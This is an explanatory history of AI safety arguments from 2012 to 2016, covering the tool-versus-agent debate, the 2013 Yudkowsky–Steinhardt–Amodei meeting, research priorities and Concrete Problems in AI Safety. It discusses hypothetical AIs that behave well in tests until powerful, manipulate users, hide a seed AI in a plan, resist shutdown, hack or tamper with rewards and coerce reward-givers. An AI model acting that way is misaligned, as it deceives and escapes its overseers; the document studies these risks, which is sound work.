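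Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he is certain to die soon, whatever he does. He then kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Designers can avoid this by scoring the tool on how well things turn out for the patient, but then a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

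Karnofsky's definition excludes this example, because his tool displays a calculation it has already finished and doesn't choose the display for its effects. The example does apply once the designers start to optimise the explanation, which they will be tempted to do if people can't understand the plain readout. The main issue is therefore whether the readout is readable, as the two sides found the following year. They had already begun to argue about this in the comments. Karnofsky guessed that the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had good ways to see why their program recommended what it did. Yudkowsky pointed out that the winning program blended 107 algorithms.

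He also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without first getting a person's approval. Users notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overlook the rest.

### Why tools might turn into agents

A safe tool helps only if people keep using it as a tool. Tallinn had told Karnofsky that it would be trivial to write a short master program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and carries it out. His example was a program that keeps asking for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that competing groups would be under great pressure to cut the time their machines spend waiting for a human.

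Karnofsky accepted most of this. In the 2012 essay, he answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power wouldn't slow down to apply anyone's Friendliness theory. This is a decent argument against relying on the theory, but it doesn't show that tool AIs will remain tools.

Gwern later made the economic argument at length. A firm that has a person approve every step must pay that person and wait for each approval. In trading or driving, a rival that doesn't will be faster and cheaper, so agents will spread even if nobody particularly wants them to. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the computing time.

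The economic half of the argument is strong where decisions are fast and mistakes do little harm, but weaker where one mistake can ruin the owner or the law requires a signature. The other half is less certain, because a system might get most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and only later be given a small addition that lets it act. That possibility wouldn't help Karnofsky's case, since his tool would then be one small addition away from being an agent.

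A tool may become an agent even without a competitor. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so the best plan may well be to let it run as an agent.

The distinction between tools and agents remained in use after the debate. RAND has modelled the economics of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World", and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the point that companies build agents because customers want them.

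### Statistical tests and a change of context

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met with Karnofsky and two young Stanford scientists to argue about MIRI's strategy. The scientists were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt drafted a short summary of the group's disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published. Yudkowsky felt that the summary expressed his views poorly and supplied his own versions. The 62-page edited transcript, also from MIRI (2014), is a better guide to what each participant would concede.

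Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to do what they actually guarantee. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, and every draw is independent and from the same barrel, he was happy to believe that the next has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A standard formula agrees with him. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that the next draw fails after $n$ successes is

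$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

which is 1 in 1,002 for a thousand successes.

His objection was that a superintelligence in the real world is not another draw from the barrel. Write $D$ for the range of situations in the tests and $D'$ for the range in use. In general, the most that the tests can establish is

$$\Pr_{D'}(\text{failure}) \le \Pr_{D}(\text{failure}) + d(D, D'),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two ranges are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the system in use faces only situations that it never met in testing, $d$ is 1 and the tests guarantee nothing. To promise more, people need to know something about how the system works.

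Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time. He argued that a program that copes only with what it has seen will break long before it becomes powerful, so any powerful program must already be robust to change. His example was the brain, which keeps working after losing a part. Yudkowsky thought the brain better supported his own side, because evolution kept whatever had worked the last few million times, and then people's environment changed to include high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people don't malfunction that badly.

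Yudkowsky reused the smiling-faces example from his dispute with Hibbard to illustrate an AI that behaves well in every test until it gains enough power. Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI very strange, because it must have had a detailed model of what makes people smile, yet somebody had given it an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky said that the AI had understood the difference between a smile and happiness throughout, and that the programmers had misunderstood because they had only a record of good behaviour.

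Amodei retreated to the more modest claim that perhaps most AIs capable of ending the world would misunderstand the world and fail harmlessly before they could do so, in which case safety would be correlated with working properly. Yudkowsky accepted a correlation, but only because an AI has to work in order to be safe, and he thought an AI could work without being safe.

Yudkowsky was right that robustness to change doesn't settle the matter. Robustness keeps a program competent in new surroundings, and he feared a program that competently pursued the wrong goal. But Steinhardt's observation counts against the idea that the first bad surprise will come from a superintelligence, because if weaker systems also meet new situations, some of them will go wrong in small ways that people can study. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters that grew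 gradually worse. He expected self-improvement to be too sudden for that, so much of this dispute was about how fast AI would improve.

### The concept of what people want

Steinhardt asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs if a machine can learn both. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. A machine that believes things fall upwards makes bad predictions, and its working parts can be used to detect the error. But if an error changes a tenth of its utility function, he argued, the other nine tenths provide no way to detect it.

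Steinhardt suggested that researchers had already begun to teach machines goals. A person drives a car, and a program assumes that the driver is maximising some utility function from a family it has been given, such as

$$U = \theta_1 \cdot \text{smoothness} + \theta_2 \cdot \text{grip} - \theta_3 \cdot \text{time off the road},$$

and works out which values of $\theta$ best explain the driving. (The formula is only an illustration, but these are roughly the features he mentioned.) Yudkowsky hadn't heard of this line of work. He asked whether the program had formed the idea of slipperiness for itself, which would have impressed him, and Steinhardt admitted that people had classified the roads beforehand. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky objects that it would be extremely hard to write down a family of functions that contains what people really want, unless the family contains more or less everything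 a computer can calculate.

They then argued about whether a machine would form the right concepts without being given them. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine can predict everything that will happen in her hospital room without deciding whether she is still a person. He called such a category unnatural, meaning that a machine could learn to predict well without drawing the line where people would.

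Steinhardt granted that a machine can't learn what to value from facts alone, unless somebody ties the values to something it can get feedback on. But he thought an AI would form all these categories anyway, to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky said the category it needs is whatever makes people say yes, which includes every way of fooling them.

Steinhardt replied that a machine will predict people better if it distinguishes between the reasons they agree, since they may have thought the matter through, responded to an emotional appeal, or had someone stimulate their cerebral cortex. Yudkowsky accepted that each of these is a natural category. Steinhardt then claimed that a person's actual desires would be one of the machine's thousand or so concepts of this kind, though the machine might not treat it differently from the others.

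Yudkowsky did not accept that. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and he would want to know what somebody would choose without this quirk. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips has no reason to work that out. Amodei compared a crack addict with someone living a fulfilled life and argued that their brains must be doing different things. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a machine that understands both brains in enough detail can predict each of them without a category for lives that go well.

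Steinhardt argued more convincingly than Yudkowsky that the machine's model would distinguish real approval from manufactured approval. People change their minds when they find out that somebody has fooled them, and a machine that can't predict this has a poor model of people. Modelling what people would want on reflection is a much bigger step, and Yudkowsky's doubts about it are more convincing. More importantly, Steinhardt conceded that the machine would have these concepts but that nothing would connect them to its actions. Both men therefore left open how people could pick out one concept among many and get the machine to act on it.

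### Whether a question-answerer needs goals

Karnofsky interrupted to say that everyone was talking as if somebody would have to write a utility function, give it to an AI and start it running. Steinhardt agreed, and said he had been choosing topics that didn't depend on that assumption.

Yudkowsky had written years earlier that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Steinhardt tried to put the disagreement in terms of a particular machine, one that turns an English question into a precise logical and probabilistic form and works out the answer from a large database. Amodei thought people could plausibly build it. As Steinhardt understood Yudkowsky, a machine that really understood English would come with so much other reasoning that it would end up with goals.

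Yudkowsky then surprised Steinhardt and Amodei by saying that a goal-free oracle might be possible, but would take another 50 years of work beyond what Friendly AI needed. He expected people to build powerful AI with the help of earlier AIs, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help to design anything. The two mentioned compilers and proof assistants, which already help programmers and have essentially no goals. Steinhardt summed up Yudkowsky's view of a machine with no goals at any level as "safe but too slow", and Yudkowsky corrected this to "safe but hard to make". Amodei said this was new to him, because he had thought Yudkowsky considered the idea unsafe or incoherent.

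Amodei asked about a machine that searches and scores options internally but does nothing at the top level except print an answer. Yudkowsky said that goals at a low level without goals at a high level made no sense to him. He didn't mind a machine that scores things unless it scores consequences, which Karnofsky's tool has to do because it makes plans. Yudkowsky expected people to follow such a tool's advice without understanding it. Steinhardt said that he never followed Google Maps without understanding it, because its suggestions were so bad.

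Amodei suggested that designers might give a planner less chance to manipulate people by wiping its memory after each question, much as Google Maps keeps almost no information between requests. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a machine that designs the wing of a 747, loses its memory, and then designs the rest of the plane to fit. If that works, he argued, then whatever led the planner to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again.

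Amodei's next idea was better. He asked whether the machine's plans depend on how people will react to what it tells them, which avoids having to define manipulation. A designer might be able to remove that dependence, and doing so would be much easier than teaching a machine which kinds of influence are acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that manipulating people is useful for almost any goal, so the tendency will keep coming back in new forms. He compared this to a game of whack-a-mole with a hundred moles. His warning is fair for a machine that already has goals in the world, but it can't show that a question-answering system must have such goals.

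### Reading the internal state

Yudkowsky imagined people asking a planning tool for a treatment for malaria. The tool would design a facility to make the right proteins, and the design would include the seed of a small AI that would finish the job its own way. The tool would label this part something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator" rather than hide it, but the explanation would be too long for anyone to follow.

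Amodei thought that people would catch it by asking the tool what would happen over the following years, since a world with a new AI at large would look different from a world with less malaria. Yudkowsky said that somebody might have prevented the tool from predicting more than a year ahead, believing this made it safer. Steinhardt found that objection strange, and it is weak, since the designers could leave out the limit.

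Yudkowsky gave a stronger example, in which the tool's users ask the right question. They ask what colour the sky will be in 20 years. The tool answers that there won't be a sky because nanomachines will have consumed the Earth, and gives a 20-page explanation. Amodei said he would reject the plan and shut the tool off. Yudkowsky then had the tool answer that if they did, nanomachines would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should still shut it off, because they would need very high confidence in the tool's honesty to do anything else. Steinhardt added that without that confidence, using the tool as an oracle was already dangerous.

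How hard such a machine would be to understand depended on what kind of machine it was, and Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about the history of the field. Yudkowsky thought that researchers first find an algorithm that works, then try to see inside it, and use it anyway if that proves hard. Steinhardt thought that researchers do both at the same time, because nobody can get a large program to work without debugging it. Yudkowsky recalled an example he had come up with for a book chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a bank's neural network rejects black applicants without ever seeing their race, by using something correlated with it. He said that something very similar had since happened.

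He also said that people used to favour neural networks almost because nobody understood them. Steinhardt pointed out that neural networks were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky mentioned deep belief networks, a newer method, as something quite different, and Steinhardt said these were just rebranded neural networks.

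Yudkowsky was mistaken, since a neural network had won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before. He then said that the mystique had gone and that people now liked methods with theoretical justification and transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed, even though he knew that neural networks were winning. If Yudkowsky's own account of how researchers behave was right, there was little reason to expect the field to become more transparent.

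Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate. Yudkowsky didn't go quite so far, because he didn't think extra effort on transparency would be enough unless AI turned out to be naturally easy to read. Karnofsky later raised what he called a good argument, and the main objection to his own tool AI proposal, that the tool's readout might be too complicated for a person to understand. People would then have to trust the machine or discard it. They might need a second intelligent machine to understand the readout, and that machine could also manipulate them. He still thought a readable tool was possible, and much safer than an attempt to work out Friendliness in advance.

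### Adding safety late

Muehlhauser said near the start of the meeting that the fastest route to general AI was probably some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI programs. So MIRI's side already accepted that the first powerful AI might come from ordinary methods, but they doubted that anybody could make it safe. Muehlhauser compared the problem to designing autopilot software, which engineers approach quite differently from a program that only has to solve a problem cheaply.

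Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Insisting on building it in from the start would require less technical work, but they would have to persuade many more people to do things their way.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would build a Friendly AI using a vision system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years, one that saw about as well as a person and was built by statistical learning with no thought for safety. Yudkowsky said that to a large extent he would. He was happy with a learned part if people understood the learning algorithm and the part only formed beliefs. He became nervous if it chose actions, and more so if it controlled how the AI modified itself. He had no great objection to the machine learning of the day at its current level of power, but he would worry if somebody ran the same algorithms on a computer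 the size of the moon. He didn't believe that people could take a finished system made of such parts and make it safe afterwards.

Karnofsky had a different reason for wanting to postpone the hard problems. He accepted that people would have to solve them, but he thought they should do it when they had an AI to experiment on, and in 2013 they had only theory. He put the chance of solving Friendly AI without better tools at about zero, so he thought it was, if anything, harder than Yudkowsky did. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them.

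Towards the end, Yudkowsky gave an example of a problem that people could work on immediately, which was how to design an agent that keeps its shutdown button when it modifies itself. Soares later discussed the same off-switch problem in his talk at Google. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a digit every thousand instructions or so and stops when the digit is 1. Yudkowsky said that this was a property of the computer, not of the mind running on it. The agent could still put its hand in the way when somebody reaches for the button, or build itself a new computer without one.

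Steinhardt said that he got worried whenever Yudkowsky mentioned rational agents. He considered classical decision theory a bad framework for AI, and he thought much of the reasoning depended on the assumption that an AI will look like a rational agent. Once he understood the problem, he agreed that the difficult version was important. But he expected it to run into several other unsolved problems, and he would have started with the one that had the fewest prerequisites. Yudkowsky said that he had arrived at the shutdown button this way.

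## Machine-learning researchers state their own concerns, 2014 to 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could take control of the world and use it for a goal that takes no account of people. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates joined the discussion, and funders set aside ten million dollars for research on making AI safe and beneficial.

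Researchers in the field began to voice their concerns publicly. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published an early response, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, on a computing blog that January. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was a past president. They set out their views in full that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

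Also in January 2015, people at a conference on the future of AI helped draft a list of research worth doing. An early version is dated 23 January, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is the finished text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities, although some critics called them "anti-AI".

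### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), Dietterich and Horvitz doubted the idea that much of MIRI's work had started from, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that a chain of machines, each designing a more intelligent successor, runs counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. They gave no example, but a simple one is a program that has to make $n$ yes-or-no decisions and can only try every combination. That takes

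$$2^n$$

trials, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time. If most of intelligence were like this, each generation of machines would gain less than the one before.

They conceded that nobody had studied the possibility formally and that self-design might still lead to significant jumps in ability. The concession matters because the same limits apply to human brains. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect progress to slow at some point, but not near the human level in particular.

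Russell and colleagues left open whether an intelligence explosion would happen. They quoted a panel that AAAI had set up in 2008, whose members were mostly sceptical of an explosion but still wanted research on it. They compared such research to home insurance, which is worth a modest sum even though the house will probably not burn down. Few researchers would say with great confidence that broadly human-level AI had a negligible chance of arriving in the foreseeable future, and experts had been wrong about such things before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison justifies spending something on research, but it is imperfect because insurance pays out if the house burns down, whereas the research might turn out to be useless.

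Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted computer scientists to investigate any way that people might lose control of machines, even if the risk was very small and far off. But they thought it more important to work on the systems that people were already starting to trust with serious decisions. They pointed out that even a system that isn't very intelligent can be dangerous if it controls large weapons or financial markets and nobody watches it carefully.

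### Building the right system

Russell and colleagues divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't do something unwanted. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. Control means making sure people can still correct it once it is running.

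A verification theorem has the form

$$\text{the environment satisfies } \phi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the behaviour satisfies } \psi.$$

A system with a perfect proof can still go wrong, because the assumption $\phi$ may be false in the real world or $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement. Suppose people ask a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. It will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check $\psi$ against.

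Only some of the priorities concern learned systems. Several of the long-term ones are MIRI's research problems, including how a self-modifying system can trust its successor and how to design a system that doesn't resist being switched off. Bill Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser were among those who gave feedback on the draft.

One problem with learned systems is that guarantees about them are weak. Learning theory offers bounds that hold "probably" and "approximately". In a standard textbook version, a program picks one rule from a set $H$ and the rule fits all $n$ of its training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new cases, provided that

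$$n \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A network with 100,000 weights, each stored as 32 binary digits, can represent up to $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ rules, so guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes about 220 million examples. Networks often do well with far fewer examples, but this formula can't explain why. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Russell and colleagues called such assumptions somewhat unrealistic and the sample sizes prohibitive.

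"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also called for research on how a machine's learned versions of high-level human concepts generalise, or fail to, in radically new situations. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about this for years using a thought experiment about smiley faces. The paper presented it as a question that researchers could test experimentally, and noted that little work had been done on it. It suggested that if machines could learn some concepts reliably, people might use those concepts to define tasks and limits for much more capable systems.

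Russell and colleagues expected a separate problem with reinforcement learning, in which a sufficiently capable system would try to manipulate or take direct control of its reward signal. They likened this to Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

Dietterich and Horvitz named five classes of risk. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", named after the story that Wiener had used, was the closest to the vacuum cleaner example. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 mph. They considered many superintelligence scenarios to be variations on this problem. Their remedy was a system that works out what people intend, checks whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable, and stops to ask when it is unsure.

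This is a sensible requirement for a car, but it doesn't settle the dispute over smiling faces, which was about whether a machine that knows what people mean will act on that knowledge. Dietterich and Horvitz said what a good system should do with its understanding without explaining how training would make it do so.

They also listed ordinary bugs as a risk, including the difficulty of guaranteeing that a learned system behaves properly, especially in unforeseen situations. They suggested a second process that monitors the system's behavior, compares it with the designer's core intentions and intervenes if something looks wrong. This helps when the intentions are easy to state, as with a speed limit. Otherwise the second process needs an accurate model of what people want, which the first may lack. In a Communications of the ACM video about the article, Dietterich gave the example of a medical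 system whose patient has a new disease, and called robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

The other risks they raised were cyberattacks, control shared between people and machines, and economic harm. An attacker can change how a learned system behaves by tampering with its training data, without touching the program. Shared control is dangerous when a machine suddenly hands a task back to someone who hasn't been paying close attention, as has happened with airline pilots and autopilots. They thought automation was at least part of the reason median wages had fallen behind economic output per person.

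### Ordinary and extraordinary engineering

Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 and wrote the most detailed account of what was wrong with machine learning itself. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), he argued that AI deserves as much care as engineers give to a bridge and, tentatively, that it needs precautions beyond that. He still expected AI to be good for humanity on balance.

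He didn't think machine-learning researchers were bad engineers. They wrote good software, but they had no mature methods for engineering the models that the software produced. He listed four defects of these models:

- They are opaque. Many have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so people usually study a model by examining its mistakes one at a time, which takes a lot of work even when the task is narrow.
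- They are monolithic. An engineer can't easily isolate one part of a model from the rest. If several models form a chain, each is tuned to the inputs it was trained on, so a change to one can upset all the others.
- They are fragile. Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu had tested a program that labels names in text, and its accuracy dropped from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same.
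- They are poorly understood. Even someone who can follow how a model reached its last answer may be unable to predict whether it will work somewhere new.

The name-labelling result puts a number on $d$, the distance between two ranges of situations that limited what tests could guarantee in the 2013 dispute. The failure rate rose from 8% to 42%, so

$$d \ge 0.42 - 0.08 = 0.34.$$

The two datasets therefore differed much more than they appeared to. Steinhardt had argued in 2013 that any powerful program must already be robust to change. The result shows how far ordinary methods were from producing the robustness he expected, but it doesn't contradict him, because the program was not powerful.

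The second defect complicates a proposal in the research priorities. Russell and colleagues hoped to verify large systems by building them from separate parts, such as a model of the world and a utility function, and combining guarantees about each part. Steinhardt wrote that a chain of learned models can be even harder to manage than a single large one. If he was right, people would have to learn to build systems differently before they could verify them this way.

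For the second question, Steinhardt considered only risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. He described five: AI-aided cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, a capable AI that pursues too narrow a goal, a sudden rise in unemployment, and institutions that depend on systems nobody understands. He thought each was unlikely but plausible, and that the total could still be large. If each had a 5% chance, to use an invented figure, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

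$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Steinhardt gave several reasons why AI might be harder to control than a bridge. A bridge has to do only a few things, such as stay standing, and engineers can measure the properties that matter, such as tensile strength. People will want an AI to do many things, and nobody knew which short list of properties would make it safe. An AI that acts like an agent also has far more ways to behave, so people may fail to foresee how it will pursue a goal. It might also learn so quickly that people can't correct it by trial and error. This could happen without an intelligence explosion if a machine learned from experience and ran much faster than a brain.

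His last reason was nearly the one Yudkowsky had given him in 2013, that the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but may never correct its values. Steinhardt now considered this difference fundamental and didn't expect better technology to remove it. He still rejected the strongest form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But he thought the difficulty of teaching values often led to similar conclusions.

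### Research that helps now and later

A common objection was that it was too early to study these risks. Steinhardt found this reasonable in the abstract, but he thought that people already understood some of the risks and that some would arise in the medium term. He also thought much of the research would make existing systems easier to use, so it would be worth doing even if the distant risks never arose.

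He proposed five lines of work. The first was to design algorithms that learn values instead of relying on hand-written ones. The second was to study how a program can infer something it never observes, such as a person's values, from indirect evidence. The third was formal specification, which is hard even for simple tasks. A program may transcribe speech almost perfectly, but nobody knows how to formally specify what it has done right. The fourth was transparency, because people who understand how an AI makes decisions should find it relatively easy to ensure that it does good. The fifth was to map out particular risks with help from economists and security experts.

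In MIRI's agenda for learned systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) wanted solutions that would still work for systems much more capable than those of the day. They ruled out any solution that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. For instance, a hidden camera might keep an office robot honest, but only until the robot finds out about it.

This is a fair test, and some near-term research fails it. But it is hard to apply in advance, because people may not know what a method depends on until they have tried it on several generations of systems. Steinhardt's case is strongest for transparency, because researchers had real networks to practise on and Yudkowsky had also said that success would make the problem easier. It is weaker for value learning, because people who can predict what shoppers will buy may still know very little about how to direct a machine that can do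 almost anything. In 2016 Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed five problems for machine-learning researchers to work on.

### Learning preferences from behaviour

Russell himself proposed inverse reinforcement learning, a method of value learning he had suggested in 1998. The machine watches how somebody behaves and infers the reward, as in the driver example Steinhardt gave Yudkowsky. The research priorities mention it as one possible way for machines to acquire values that nobody can write down.

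In 2016 Russell and his Berkeley colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning. They treated the person and the robot as players in a game who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

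Suppose an office robot doesn't know whether Ana cares more about quiet or about a clean floor, and considers the two equally likely. It assumes that someone who prefers quiet turns the vacuum cleaner off during 90% of phone calls, and that someone who prefers a clean floor does so during 20%. Ana takes a call and turns it off. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{quiet} \mid \text{off}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82.$$

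During her next call, the robot can vacuum, wait or ask. Let vacuuming be worth 10 to Ana if she prefers a clean floor and −10 if she prefers quiet. Waiting is worth 0, and a question costs 1 because it interrupts her. The robot expects

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{vacuum:}\quad & 0.18 \times 10 - 0.82 \times 10 = -6.4\\
\text{wait:}\quad & 0\\
\text{ask:}\quad & 0.18 \times 10 - 1 = 0.8
\end{aligned}$$

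so it asks. Nobody had to program it to be polite. It asks because it is unsure and her answer is worth more than the interruption costs.

A robot that is unsure of Ana's preferences also has a reason to let her switch it off, because it can treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that it is making a mistake. By contrast, the agent in Soares's talk gained nothing by keeping its off button working.

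The weakness is that this reason disappears as the robot becomes certain. If the robot hadn't asked, and Ana had turned off the vacuum cleaner during a second call, its estimate would have risen to 95%. A question would then be worth about −0.5, so the robot would wait without asking. But both calls may have been with her bank, and she may usually prefer a clean floor. In that case, the robot would leave the floor dirty because it had wrongly assumed that the calls were typical and become confident.

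Steinhardt's main concern about learning from behaviour was the more general one that people often act immorally, their values change, and what they do now is inconsistent with the values they would ideally hold. A machine that watches a smoker who is trying to quit may infer that he wants cigarettes. Asking people directly doesn't solve this, since they are often wrong about what they value. Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed the lower standard of what most people would judge normal or reasonable. That standard is enough to make a car slow down on the way to the airport, but it would be a poor guide for a very powerful machine, because most people in the past have considered some terrible things normal.

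Small errors also become more serious as a machine becomes more capable, as they did with Hibbard's happiness recogniser. A capable machine will search far beyond the situations in which its model of someone's preferences is accurate, and the cooperative robot would stop to ask before acting only if it was still unsure about what it found there.

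## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and its first tests, 2016 to 2017

By 2016 Dario Amodei had moved from biophysics into machine learning and worked at Baidu and Google. He noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clean recordings of American speakers and then do terribly on accents or background noise. He saw a similar failure in Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He looked for research on such failures and found a fair amount, but the work on different problems was largely unconnected. He gave this account to Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*.

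In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the existing research together in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and proposed much more. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Their coauthors were Jacob Steinhardt; Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory. The paper described five problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices.

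### What counts as an accident

The paper is about accidents. An accident happens when someone designs and deploys a system for a task they have in mind, perhaps only vaguely, and the system does something harmful that nobody expected. It is not an accident in this sense when a criminal uses a system to hurt people, or when a company foresees the harm and goes ahead.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. Sometimes the designer can tell good behaviour from bad, for instance by asking a person, but can't do so often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few answers it gets. Sometimes the objective is fine, but the system makes bad decisions while it is still learning, or because its training data were too few or badly chosen.

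This scheme does not obviously cover a failure that Soares expected from gradient descent, in which a system understands its surroundings well but has learned to pursue something other than the objective it was given. Amodei and colleagues assume that a system with perfect beliefs would behave correctly if its objective were right. Their five problems are mostly about rewards and beliefs, and they largely assume that a trained system will pursue its reward.

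### Side effects

If people reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, nothing else in the room affects its score. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over because that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty that would carry over between tasks, since a robot that paints should also avoid knocking over furniture.

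The simplest candidate penalises any difference between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its state at the start, $s_0$:

$$R' = R - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures the difference and $\lambda$ sets how much it costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the box earns 10 points and every minute costs 1. The straight route takes one minute and breaks the vase, while the detour takes three. If $d$ counts the objects that have changed, including the box, the robot's options are

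$$\begin{aligned}
\text{straight:}\quad & 10 - 1 - 2\lambda = 9 - 2\lambda\\
\text{detour:}\quad & 10 - 3 - \lambda = 7 - \lambda\\
\text{stay put:}\quad & 0
\end{aligned}$$

The detour is the robot's best option only if $\lambda$ is between 2 and 7. Below 2, saving the vase isn't worth two minutes, and above 7, the robot does best by leaving the box where it is. A designer who doesn't know what the robot might break will have trouble guessing the range.

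A worse problem is that a robot with this penalty resists all change, whoever causes it. Suppose $\lambda$ is 3 and Ana carries her mug from her desk to the kitchen while the robot is working. The room now differs from its starting state in one more way, so the robot loses 3 points. If it can fetch the mug in two minutes, it gains a point overall by putting the mug back on her desk.

A better version replaces $s_0$ with the state the room would be in if the robot had stood still. Ana's mug would be in the kitchen either way, so the robot has no reason to touch it. But standing still can be harmful, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may drop it. The penalty also depends on how people describe the room. A spinning fan changes constantly under one description and not at all under another.

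Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI described a further difficulty in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The penalty also covers the benefits people wanted from the task. If a robot builds a house for someone, it can lower its measured impact by keeping the owner out. The office robot would score higher if Ana never opened the box.

### Reward hacking

A robot can also exploit its reward. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If a designer rewards it for using bleach, because a robot that uses a lot of bleach usually gets a lot of cleaning done, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

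Amodei and colleagues suspected that reward hacking was a "deep and general problem" and not a series of unrelated design mistakes. A cleaning robot's camera shows only part of the office, so designers end up rewarding what the camera shows. A complicated system has more bugs for an agent to exploit. Computing a reward for something as abstract as cleanliness may require a neural network, and strange inputs can fool neural networks. Some physical device also has to calculate the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with that device. They were particularly worried about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

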